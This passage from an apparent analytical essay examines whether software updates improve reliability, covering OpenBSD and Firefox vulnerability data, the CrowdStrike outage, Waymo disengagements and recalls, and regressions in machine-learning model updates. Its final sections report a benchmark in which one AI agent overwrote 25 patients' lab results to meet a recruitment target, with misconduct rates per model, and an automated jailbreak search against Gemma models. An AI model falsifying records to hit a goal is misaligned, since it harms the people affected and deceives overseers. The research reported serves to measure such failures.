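| 2.9 | 2.23 | 4 | 1.8 |
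| 3.0 | 0.63 | 5 | 7.9 |

With counts this small, much of the variation could be due to chance. Version 2.4 also added encryption software, which may have attracted attention from people looking for vulnerabilities. Renamed files inflate the line counts for versions 2.6 and 2.9, so the true densities for those versions are higher than the table shows.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox web browser. Vulnerabilities per line of code generally fell in both programs, but the rate in newly added code fluctuated with no clear improvement. They conclude that the software became more secure, but that its developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

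In the OpenBSD record, vulnerability density declined except at version 5.6, where it rose slightly. The new code in that version contained 9 vulnerabilities. Reliability therefore grew overall, but not with every release. Even when density falls, a release may not be an improvement. If a program has 100 vulnerabilities in 10 million lines, adding 5 million lines with 30 vulnerabilities lowers the density from 10 to 8.7 per million lines, but an attacker now has 130 vulnerabilities to choose from.

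### Who is looking for the faults

A count of reported vulnerabilities depends on how hard people look for them, and Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that they had no measure of that effort. If half as many people had searched the original code in the second half of their study, reports would have fallen by about half without any change in the software. They also treated a vulnerability as ended on the date of the first attempted repair, even if that repair was faulty. This is sensible for tracking discoveries but makes repairs look more successful than they were.

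In an earlier paper, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that people find vulnerabilities in a given piece of software at a constant rate for long periods. Three of the four systems he studied showed no convincing decline in that rate. Ozment and Schechter reply that his database did not reliably record when vulnerabilities were introduced. The systems also differed, since OpenBSD's developers had made security a priority.

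*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) studied a decade of vulnerabilities in open and closed software and found that factors outside the software affected how quickly vulnerabilities were found much more than the software's quality did. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found that at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, the number of vulnerability fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them. More people may produce more fixes, or more vulnerabilities may draw in more people. Either way, the number of fixes is a poor measure of how many faults remain.

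Measuring exposure properly makes predictions much more accurate when the faults cause failures in ordinary use. In week 15 of testing Tandem's release 4, a model based on calendar time predicted 457 defects in total, while one based on hours of program execution predicted 48. Testers and users eventually found 51. For vulnerabilities, the equivalent of execution time would be hours of skilled searching, which hardly anyone records.

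### Twice as many changes

If the share of changes that do harm stays the same, more changes mean more harmful ones. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes), within twelve months. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

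Reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier changes, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, but their number grew. He et al. estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, while all pull requests per developer rose 1.8-fold. The company's total number of reverts rose more than 1.4-fold because it also had more active developers.

For a fleet operator, the effect of a similar speed-up depends on how the operator releases the extra changes. If 1% of changes are harmful, an update with 50 changes has about a 40% chance of including at least one harmful change, and an update with 100 has about a 63% chance. The operator could keep updates at 50 changes and release them twice as often, but each version would then cover half as many miles before being replaced, leaving less data for detecting a regression.

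Faster development may also steepen the reliability growth trend. At the company in the study, bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, more than pull requests overall. If most of those fixes work, failures could become rarer from month to month while harmful updates become more common.

Reverts are an incomplete measure of harm because they include only changes that someone noticed and decided to undo. He and colleagues also checked whether developers were more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature, and found no significant difference within 14 days. They interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out slower or less visible damage.

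Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of accepted pull requests written by people with AI received no outside review or comment. If less human review lets more harmful changes through, it may also delay their discovery, so the revert rate could be slow to reflect them.

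### Two small updates to mature software

None of these rates measures how much damage a single bad change can do. In June and July 1991, telephone service failed for millions of customers in Washington, D.C., Los Angeles, Pittsburgh and other parts of the United States. The outages began in computers that route the signals used to set up calls. Their manufacturer, DSC Communications, had changed three or four lines in a program of several million. It skipped the full set of tests because the change was small, and the new code contained a mistyped character. When a minor problem occurred, the computers flooded one another with messages and stopped working.

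Even if programmers introduced a fault in one of every hundred lines they changed, this four-line change would have had only about a 4% chance of containing one. That estimate may be fair, but it doesn't reflect how severe the resulting failure could be. These computers all ran the same code and depended on each other, so one fault could disable many of them at once.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a small configuration file to computers running Falcon, its program for detecting attacks. The file crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines needed repair by hand.

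The file required Falcon to check 21 pieces of data, but the program supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing one, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike had introduced this mismatch in February. It had since sent out four files of the same type without trouble, because none of them required a specific value for the 21st piece of data. The fault was therefore in the program for about five months before an update triggered it.

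Four successes are weak evidence, because even if each such file had a 52% chance of causing a crash, four in a row would be harmless about 5% of the time. Even a much longer record of 10,000 files without a widespread failure would, by the rule of three, still allow about one such failure a year at ten files a day.

The CrowdStrike outage is hard to fit into a growth model even in hindsight. Counting it as one failure would barely change a long record of reliability, while counting each machine adds 8.5 million failures in little more than an hour, which contradicts the usual assumption that failures occur independently. A staged release would have reduced the damage without a better forecast. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the affected machines and waited for the results, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

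## Field data from driverless cars

California has run a testing programme for self-driving cars since 2014. A human sits in the driver's seat, and each company must report how often its cars left autonomous mode and how far they drove. The reports are public, so outside statisticians can fit reliability growth models to them. Driverless cars have no safety driver to take over, so the evidence about them comes from crash statistics and recalls instead.

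### Eight models on one company's record

Zhao and colleagues fitted eight growth models to Waymo's 528 disengagements, and the models gave different predictions of the distance to the next one. Goel-Okumoto predicted longer distances than the others, while Littlewood's model and Littlewood-Verrall predicted shorter ones. Checks of past forecasts showed that most of the models consistently predicted distances that were too long or too short, and that Musa-Okumoto was the best calibrated.

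Goel-Okumoto's forecasts were probably too optimistic because the model's failure rate falls exponentially towards zero, so they overstate progress if real improvement slows down. Littlewood-Verrall's pessimism is harder to interpret. The model allows for fixes that make the software less reliable, but its poor calibration here doesn't mean that none of Waymo's updates did so. Its forecasts depend on both the average trend and how widely the failure rates scatter, and either could have made them too pessimistic.

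Recalibration, which corrects a model's forecasts using its past errors, brought the predictions much closer together. It removed most of the bias from most of the models, although it made Musa-Okumoto slightly more pessimistic. After the 400th disengagement, four recalibrated models were about equally accurate, and all four were more accurate than the recalibrated Goel-Okumoto, which was still too optimistic. These four models produced the estimated median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. If the gaps are exponentially distributed, the average is roughly 10,000 to 11,500 miles.

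Waymo had published only monthly totals, averaging about ten disengagements a month, so Zhao and colleagues had to simulate most of the individual gaps between disengagements. They repeated the simulation to see how much it affected the results. The month-to-month trend comes from Waymo's data, but the gaps within each month follow the random pattern that many growth models assume. This may make the models look better calibrated than they would with true event times.

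In the two years from December 2017, Waymo's cars averaged one disengagement per 12,100 miles, a little better than predicted. This is only a weak check on the forecast because the two records overlap. The forecast used 51 months of data from a programme that began in 2014, so those data must run into 2018.

### Four companies over two years

Since December 2017, companies have had to report the date of each disengagement. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, used the first two years of dated reports from Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox, which had all tested extensively on California roads. They modelled each car's failure rate as its mileage multiplied by a baseline that changes over time. They tried three standard growth curves for the baseline, and a flexible one that can rise and fall repeatedly.

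Hong and colleagues conclude that reliability improved overall. In their best standard curves, Waymo's disengagement rate fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 per thousand miles, Cruise's from 0.2 to 0.05, and Pony AI's from 10 to 0.1, while Zoox's stayed at about 0.6.

Pan and colleagues reanalysed the same data in 2026 with a simpler model, in which each company's rate changes by a constant percentage every month. They also allowed for the clustering of disengagements. Converted to yearly changes, their estimates are:

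| Company | Thousand miles | Disengagements | Per thousand miles | Change in rate per year | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2,710 | 224 | 0.083 | −22% | −47% to +13% |
| Cruise | 1,279 | 154 | 0.120 | −58% | −68% to −44% |
| Pony AI | 191 | 43 | 0.225 | −83% | −94% to −53% |
| Zoox | 98 | 58 | 0.593 | +10% | −36% to +89% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest disengagement rate, because it drove more than twice as far as anyone else. The estimated decline in its rate looks weakly significant if the events are independent. After allowing for clustering, the range of estimates includes an increase, and Pan and colleagues advise continuing to monitor the rate rather than reporting progress.

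The two analyses conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Hong and colleagues report the curve that fits best, which isn't a test of whether the decline is real. Based on their published estimates for Waymo, the curve rises from about 0.076 to 0.094 disengagements per thousand miles over the first eight months, then falls to about 0.056 by the end. The early rise is uncertain, since the 95% range for the parameter that produces it also allows a curve that only falls.

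For Waymo and Pony AI, the flexible curve fits clearly better than any standard curve, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. So their rates probably moved up and down around the trend. A bad release could have caused this, but so could a change of routes or a difficult month.

The decline at Pony AI is large but depends on very few cars. During the first 200 days, all of its disengagements came from two vehicles that drove only about ten miles a day, which is why the estimated starting rate is so high. Zoox's flat line is also uncertain, because the company drove fewer than 100,000 miles and the best-fitting standard curve, Musa-Okumoto, can't rise. If Zoox's cars had been getting slightly worse, that model would still have shown a constant rate.

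Cruise has the strongest evidence of reliability growth, but even its data can't establish that every update helped. Cruise averaged about six disengagements a month, so a release that doubled the failure rate and was in use for two weeks would have added about three, which would be hard to distinguish from normal variation. The reports give the vehicle, place, date and cause of each disengagement, along with monthly mileage. Hong and colleagues don't list software version among the reported items, so failure rates by version can't be calculated from these data for any of the four companies.

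### What a disengagement measures

A disengagement happens when the car warns the driver to take over or when the driver decides to. The count includes times when a nervous driver takes over as a precaution, but not errors that the driver fails to notice.

This would matter less if safety drivers behaved the same way throughout, since the count would then be off by a constant factor and the trend would still be right. But Zhao and colleagues expect drivers to become less able to intervene as the car improves, because they come to trust it and lose track of the situation around them. The count then depends on two things that change together, the car's errors and the driver's chance of catching them. An invented example shows how far this can mislead:

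| Version | Errors per 100,000 miles | Share the driver catches | Disengagements | Errors nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 80% | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 9 | 70% | 6.3 | 2.7 |

Disengagements fall with both updates, although the second one made the car worse. Uncaught errors, which are the ones that can lead to a crash when a safety driver is on board, rise with each update and almost triple overall.

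Many designs also include a simpler backup system that can bring the car to a safe stop. How often it succeeds depends on the kinds of error that the learned components make. An update might remove errors that the backup handled well and add a few that it can't handle. Before disengagements are used as safety evidence, Zhao and colleagues would want an analysis of how the learned components, the drivers and the backup change together. They call treating the bare count as a measure of safety potentially dangerous, partly because it gives companies a reason to lower the count without making the car safer. A company could, for instance, tell its drivers to wait longer before taking over.

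There is some evidence that disengagements and crashes don't always fall together. Zhao and colleagues cite one study in which disengagements per mile fell as companies drove further and another in which the probability of a crash per mile appeared constant. They don't consider the second result strong enough to build into a model, but if fewer disengagements reliably meant fewer crashes, one would expect the crash rate to have fallen too.

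### Crash rates without a safety driver

Crashes are a more direct measure. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports Waymo's claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

That comparison is with human drivers, not with the previous version of the software. Suppose one release made serious crashes four times as frequent. Its rate would still be a fifth of the human rate, so the company could truthfully say that this version had 80% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If the release accounted for 5% of the miles in the record, the fleet-wide reduction would drop from 95% to about 94%, and readers who saw only that figure could not tell that one release was much worse.

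Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone. Several of Waymo's recalls concern exactly this kind of behaviour.

### What the recalls trace back to

An American manufacturer that finds a safety defect must file a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator. Waymo owns its cars, so it can update their software itself, and it has often fixed a defect before filing the recall. Waymo also writes the filing, so the chronology and any explanation in it are the company's own account.

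Waymo filed at least eight recalls of its driving system from 2024 to 2026:

| Filed | Vehicles | Failure | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Hit a pickup truck under tow | Not stated |
| June 2024 | 672 | Hit a utility pole | Not stated |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit gates and chains | Not stated |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove past stopped school buses | An update |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded roads | Not stated |
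| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Not stated, but continued after a first round of remedies |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Unclear, but continued after two software remedies |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off against police hand signals | Unclear |

The number of vehicles recalled grew mainly because the fleet did. Recalls per year are also a poor measure of reliability. Waymo filed two in 2024, two in 2025 and four in 2026, while its fleet grew about tenfold, so recalls per car fell. But each recall covers a fault the company decided to report, however many failures that fault caused. The flood recall followed a single event, and the recall for gates and chains followed 16 collisions.

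Waymo left the form's space for the cause of the defect empty, or marked it "not reported", in the first six filings. Five of the six list a start date of 17 March 2022 for the affected software. This suggests that Waymo didn't trace those faults to a particular later release, though the company may have chosen the widest possible range. The exception is the school-bus recall, with a start date of 20 August 2025.

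### The school-bus update

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains what happened on that date. Waymo's software had for some time included features that keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and they had not caused this problem. The August release changed how the car predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

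So the failure came from a combination of new and old code. The new predictions may well have been better on average. Tests of the prediction component alone could have missed the problem, because the mistake was in how another part of the software used the predictions.

Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. In the first known event, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. In October, engineers found the cause while investigating a rise in how often cars passed school buses. Waymo decided on 30 October to send out a fix outside its normal release schedule, and the fix reached the cars between 5 and 17 November. By then the cars had received 12 citations for passing school buses, but had caused no collisions.

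It therefore took about seven weeks from the broad release to the first repaired cars, and about nine weeks to repair all of them. Waymo could do this because it was counting one specific kind of event. The problem would not have appeared in a chart of crashes, and might have been hard to see in a chart of all failures together. If each of the 3,067 cars drove 200 miles a day, like those in the earlier examples, the fleet covered roughly 37 million miles between mid-September and mid-November, or about 3 million miles per citation. The crash data in the 2026 insurance-pricing paper imply about 5.6 crashes per million miles, so adding the citations would raise the total by only about 6%. A modest improvement in any common type of minor crash would have hidden that increase. Citations undercount the failures, since someone has to see the car commit the violation, and the first known event didn't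 lead to a citation.

This update made one failure mode worse. The filing does not give the overall failure rate before and after the release, so it is unknown whether the update raised that rate too. The same change in prediction may have prevented more failures than it caused. Later data would not show exactly how much the repair achieved, because the release that contained the repair also included other improvements around school buses.

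### Old faults that needed unusual conditions

The first three recalls seem more likely to have come from rare situations that the software had never handled well. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle through Phoenix, partly across the neighbouring lane. A Waymo car wrongly predicted the pickup's motion and hit it, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit it too. These count as two failures in the fleet's record, but they are hardly independent, since every car was running software with the same fault and the pickup was still on the road.

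In the June 2024 case, a car pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), four conditions had to hold at once: the pole stood within the boundaries of the road with no hard edge marked on the map, the software had given it a low damage score, it was in the car's intended path, and nothing else nearby would have made the car steer clear. A map change alone can trigger a fault like this, so the remedy included a new map as well as new code.

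For the recall over collisions with gates and chains, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists seven collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and nine more between February and December 2024. Waymo already knew of the problem and was working on software updates when NHTSA opened its investigation in May 2024. It kept releasing improvements until a version dated 7 November 2024, which it says "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions. The last listed collision was on 11 December, when some cars had not yet received that version. The report doesn't give the software version of the car involved, so the collision could be either a late failure of the old software or an early failure of the new one.

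The filing doesn't identify which earlier updates were meant to fix the problem or give the change in collision rate after each one, so it doesn't show that these 16 collisions were a series of failed fixes. Their dates would also fit gradual improvement, with fewer collisions per mile in a rapidly growing fleet.

### Remedies that change where the cars drive

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that Waymo responded the same day by using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from areas when faster roads there had a high risk of flooding, while it worked on a permanent remedy.

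This sensible precaution probably made passengers safer immediately, but it changed the operational profile without changing how the car responds to deep water. Avoiding floods and handling them better look the same in the failure record. If cars no longer encounter floods, failures in floods stop, and a growth model fitted to the counts will show the software improving.

Waymo used the same kind of remedy on freeways, where its cars had more serious problems. Knutsson's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* reports that the company began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The following April, its cars started driving into construction zones.

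### Freeway construction, April to November 2026

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 entries and mentions further events without giving their number. One car drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put in place what it called operational mitigations, including better awareness of freeway closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

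Whether the April measures failed depends on how one classifies the failures. If the failure mode is entering a construction zone, the measures didn't prevent it. But the April cars had missed signs for planned closures, while the May cars drove between cones. According to the filing, the software in May had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Measures aimed at planned closures may have worked well for those closures but done nothing about cones.

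Newly permitted freeway driving was certainly part of the explanation, because a car that stays off freeways can't enter a freeway construction zone. But it may not be the whole explanation, because five months passed between the start of public freeway rides and the first listed entry into a construction zone. In that time the company may have driven more freeway miles or met more construction, or an update may have made the cars worse at recognising closures. The filing covers every freeway-capable car and all software back to March 2022, and it doesn't identify any release as the cause.

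The June remedy was a software update that improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car down when it might be inside one. Waymo also arranged more help from remote staff. It began returning its cars to freeways on 25 June, and all its driverless cars had the new software by 29 June. A spokesperson told ABC7 that Waymo had "identified an area of improvement" in its performance around these zones.

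By the autumn, cars were entering closed lanes again. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes the November filing, which reports at least eight such events between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

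Neither remedy had eliminated the failure, but it is much harder to tell whether they reduced it. The spring record has 13 entries in 38 days and the autumn record has 11 in 40 days, but nobody has published the freeway mileage for either period, and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. If the fleet drove three times as far on freeways in the autumn, the June remedy may have cut the rate by more than half. The November recall also covers Waymo's sixth-generation system, which the June recall did not, and Wilkins doesn't say how many of the eight events involved that system.

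The three entries on 9 November may not mean that the update of 6 November made matters worse, because the events clearly aren't independent. Five cars had entered construction zones on a single day in April and seven on a single day in May. When the software mishandles one closure, every car on that road may make the same mistake. At the earlier pace of eight events in 37 days, the chance of three or more in the three days after the update would be only about 3%, but that calculation assumes independence.

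The day after those entries, a Waymo car tried to overtake police officers who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Rivers quotes the department's spokesperson, who called the driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo soon stopped freeway trips in the rest of the country too.

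On 19 November the company filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One was for the closed lanes, and the other was for cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report that Waymo had already deployed an update for the second problem, and says the company was still working on a remedy for the first. The public accounts don't make clear whether the trouble with hand signals began with an update or had been there all along.

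Waymo told reporters that the recalls were "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" and that its data show it is making roads safer by preventing crashes caused by human impairment, distraction or error. Both that claim and California's can be true, because the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries and so could not have affected the crash rate. The regulator was concerned about the risk to construction workers if such an event happened again.

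Waymo is keeping its driverless cars off freeways for now because some entered closed lanes. This reduces the rate of closed-lane entries on freeways to zero, but it does not change how well the software recognises a closure, and it stops the collection of freeway data. When Waymo returns to freeways, it will probably use a software version with no driverless freeway record. The record of the older versions will include months with no reported closed-lane entries and one day with seven.

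## Experiments and incidents with updated machine-learning models

Outsiders can give the old and new versions of many machine-learning models the same cases and compare the answers one by one, which they can't do with Waymo's software. In most of these experiments, the new version does better on average but gets wrong some cases that the old version got right.

### Why retraining is not a local repair

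A programmer who corrects a line of code can break something else, but can often work out which cases use that line. A machine-learning model's behaviour comes instead from numerical weights that nearly all cases share, so changing them to correct one case can change the answer in others.

Suppose a simple detector classifies a lane as closed if 0.2 × (number of cones) + 0.5 × (number of flashing lights) is more than 1. A closed lane with four cones and no lights scores 0.8, so the detector wrongly classifies it as open. Retraining raises the weight on cones to 0.3, which lifts the score to 1.2 and corrects the mistake. But an open lane with two cones and one light beside it used to score 0.9 and now scores 1.1, so the car avoids a lane it used to take. A programmer could instead have added a rule for four cones without lights, which would not have changed the result for any other lane.

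Chance also affects which mistakes a model makes, because training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, compared two image classifiers that had the same design and training photographs but different random starting weights. Both classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, yet they differed on 10.4% of them. If the differences split evenly, replacing one classifier with the other would introduce new mistakes on about 5.2% of the images without changing the accuracy. Many settings of the weights give almost the same average error but lead to mistakes on different images.

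A more drastic problem is forgetting, in which a model trained further on new examples loses skills it had learned from old ones. Mixing old examples into the new training data can reduce forgetting but doesn't guarantee that the old skills survive intact. In one experiment by Yan and colleagues, the old model had learned 500 classes of image and the new one learned those 500 plus another 500. The error rate on images from the original classes rose from 19.3% to 23.7%. The new model had seen all the old classes in training, but it had twice as many labels to confuse them with. A fleet operator that trains its cars to recognise more kinds of object faces the same risk.

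### What a negative flip is

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Suppose an update raises a model's accuracy on 10,000 cases from 80% to 83%:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 7,600 | 400 |
| Old version wrong | 700 | 1,300 |

The 700 positive flips minus the 400 negative flips give a net gain of 300 correct answers. The two accuracy figures alone fit any number of negative flips from 0 to 1,700, so finding the 400 requires comparing the versions case by case.

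Researchers calculate the rate of negative flips in two ways. Yan and colleagues divide the negative flips by all cases, which gives 4% here. Others divide by the cases the old version got right, which gives 400/8,000, or 5%. The two rates differ more when the old version got fewer cases right.

A negative flip rate of zero is the strictest of the three claims about improvement, applied case by case.

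### Image classifiers and language tasks

The first studies tested updates that engineers would normally welcome. When Yan and colleagues replaced a small image classifier with a larger one of similar design, the error rate fell from 30.2% to 25.9%, but 4.9% of the images were negative flips, meaning that the old model had classified them correctly and the new one did not. Updating from AlexNet, a 2012 classifier, to a far more accurate one still produced about 3% negative flips.

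Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found the same pattern in language tasks, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing. They used BERT, a language model that developers adapt to a task by further training. Repeating that training with a new random seed produced negative flips on 2.3% to 4.2% of cases in four tasks, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. In the question-matching task, moving to a larger BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 points but caused negative flips on 2.8% of cases, about eight times the gain.

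Updates can also introduce new errors in tasks with more complicated outputs. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) reports that when only the random seed was changed, the new model was wrong where the old one had been right in at least 1.55% of cases. After some updates, about 30% of the new model's errors were ones the old model had not made.

Xie and colleagues found that negative flips were concentrated in certain language skills, which may make them harder to accept in exchange for a better average than flips scattered at random. They generated 500 sentence pairs for each of ten skills. The old model made no mistakes on the synonym pairs, but the larger one failed 42% of them. In one test of active and passive sentences, the larger model failed 90% of the pairs, compared with 0.1% for the old model.

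A flip rate of 3% might mean isolated errors across the test set, or that the model has lost one skill entirely. Losing a skill is a new failure mode, and pooling all the errors into a single rate hides it.

### Updates to large language models

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of four families of language models that anyone can download. They tested five updates on six sets of questions covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, and all 30 had negative flips. These are some of the results, with flips as a share of the questions the old model got right:

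| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Questions the old model got right | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | School mathematics | +3.1 | 1,196 | 31 (2.6%) |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | Programming | +6.1 | 115 | 12 (10.4%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Competition mathematics | +23.6 | 1,139 | 228 (20.0%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | General knowledge | +14.2 | 880 | 217 (24.7%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | General knowledge | −0.6 | 951 | 277 (29.1%) |
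| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | Competition mathematics | +1.8 | 449 | 248 (55.2%) |

The highest rates are probably the least meaningful. In the multiple-choice tests, the models had to answer without working through the problem, and on the hardest questions they did little better than guessing. If both models guessed at random among four options, the new one would get wrong three quarters of the questions the old one got right. The models were also small by current standards. The old model already got about nine in ten school mathematics problems right, so the low rate there is a better guide to how an update affects tasks a model does well.

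Asking each question many times helps separate real changes from lucky guesses. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two pairs of models each of 2,000 general-knowledge questions ten times. Accuracy rose from 44.9% to 47.7% between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. Most questions showed no clear change, but those that did change typically shifted by nine answers in ten, far too much to be guesswork. The paper gives two different totals for changed questions in the other pair, Llama 3 and 3.1 (426 and 591), so its exact proportions are unreliable.

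Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1 both improved in economics and psychology, but Qwen 3 gained in physics and lost ground in law, while Llama 3.1 did the reverse. A law firm that upgraded to Qwen 3 because of its higher average would have got a worse tool for its work. The operational-profile problem therefore applies to subjects as it does to roads.

Cacioli also compared the repeated answers with the usual method of asking each question once. For the Llama pair, a quarter of the changes found with single answers were not reliable, and the single-answer method missed 42% of the reliable changes. Negative flip rates based on single answers can therefore be too high or too low.

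On general-knowledge questions, negative flips occurred mostly where the old model was already unsure. When Sheng and Lu compared a random flipped question with a random unflipped one, the old model had been less confident about the flipped one 74% to 84% of the time. On one set of programming problems, the figure was between 44% and 64%, close to the 50% expected by chance. An operator who rechecked only the old version's doubtful cases would miss many of the flips.

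### Whether safety behaviour also regresses

Accuracy is what developers mostly try to raise, so it isn't surprising that it usually rises. Safety behaviour has a less regular record.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 40 office-style jobs in which breaking a rule was the easiest way to meet a target. In one, the model had to recruit 50 patients for a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 in the database were eligible. One model overwrote the laboratory results of the other 25 so they would qualify. Each job came in two wordings, one that demanded the result and one that only made it attractive. A panel of four AI models judged whether each run amounted to deliberate misconduct.

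In a 2026 revision of the paper, Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors:

| Model family | Versions | Misconduct, old | Misconduct, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% |
| GPT | 5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% |
| Qwen (small) | 3-30B to 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 to 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM | 4.6 to 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% |
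| MiniMax M | 2 to 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% |
| Qwen (large) | 3-Max to 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 to 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% |

Misconduct became less common in five model families and more common in four, but only the increases for Grok and GPT are too large to be sampling noise. All five decreases could be sampling noise, although the average severity of the models' actions clearly fell in GLM, MiniMax and Gemini. Claude Opus 4.7 showed no misconduct in 80 runs, but by the paper's calculation it could still fail in up to 8.8% of similar scenarios.

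The result is good evidence that a newer model can behave worse than an older one from the same developer. It doesn't show how often a single update makes behavior worse, because some of the pairs skip versions. The jobs were also invented to tempt the models into misconduct, so the percentages don't estimate how often it happens in real use.

In one study, Google's Gemma models became less safe and then safer. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) describes an automated search for prompts that make each model produce harmful content. The search succeeded 19% of the time against Gemma 2, 34% against Gemma 3 and 12% against Gemma 4. Because there were only three runs per model, the paper describes this order as suggestive, not established.

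The paper's more important finding for anyone who tests updates is that only 1.4% to 7.9% of the prompts that had worked on one generation still worked on another. A developer who tests a new version only with the attacks that beat the old one would therefore conclude that the new version is very safe, even though a new search would find many more weaknesses. Fault reports from earlier versions of a car could mislead its engineers in the same way.

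Other comparisons are more favourable to newer versions. *Phare* (2025) found that newer Llama and DeepSeek models responded better than older ones of comparable size when users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), safety violations generally declined with release date, consistently for Claude and GPT but unevenly for Gemini and Qwen. GPT models improved steadily in this study but got clearly worse in another, probably because the studies measured different behaviour. Improving a model's other abilities can also make it less safe. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) found that a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 tuned for long reasoning was more vulnerable on several safety measures than the standard version.

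Together, these studies support the belief that newer models are usually safer in the ways developers have worked on, but not the belief that each version is at least as safe as the last.

### What the remedies achieve and what they cost

Engineers can train a new model to agree with the old one. In distillation, the training process penalises differences between the two models' outputs. Copying everything would preserve the old model's mistakes, so Yan and colleagues give more weight to cases the old model got right. For each training case, the quantity to minimise is

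usual training loss + (*α* + *βc*) × *D*

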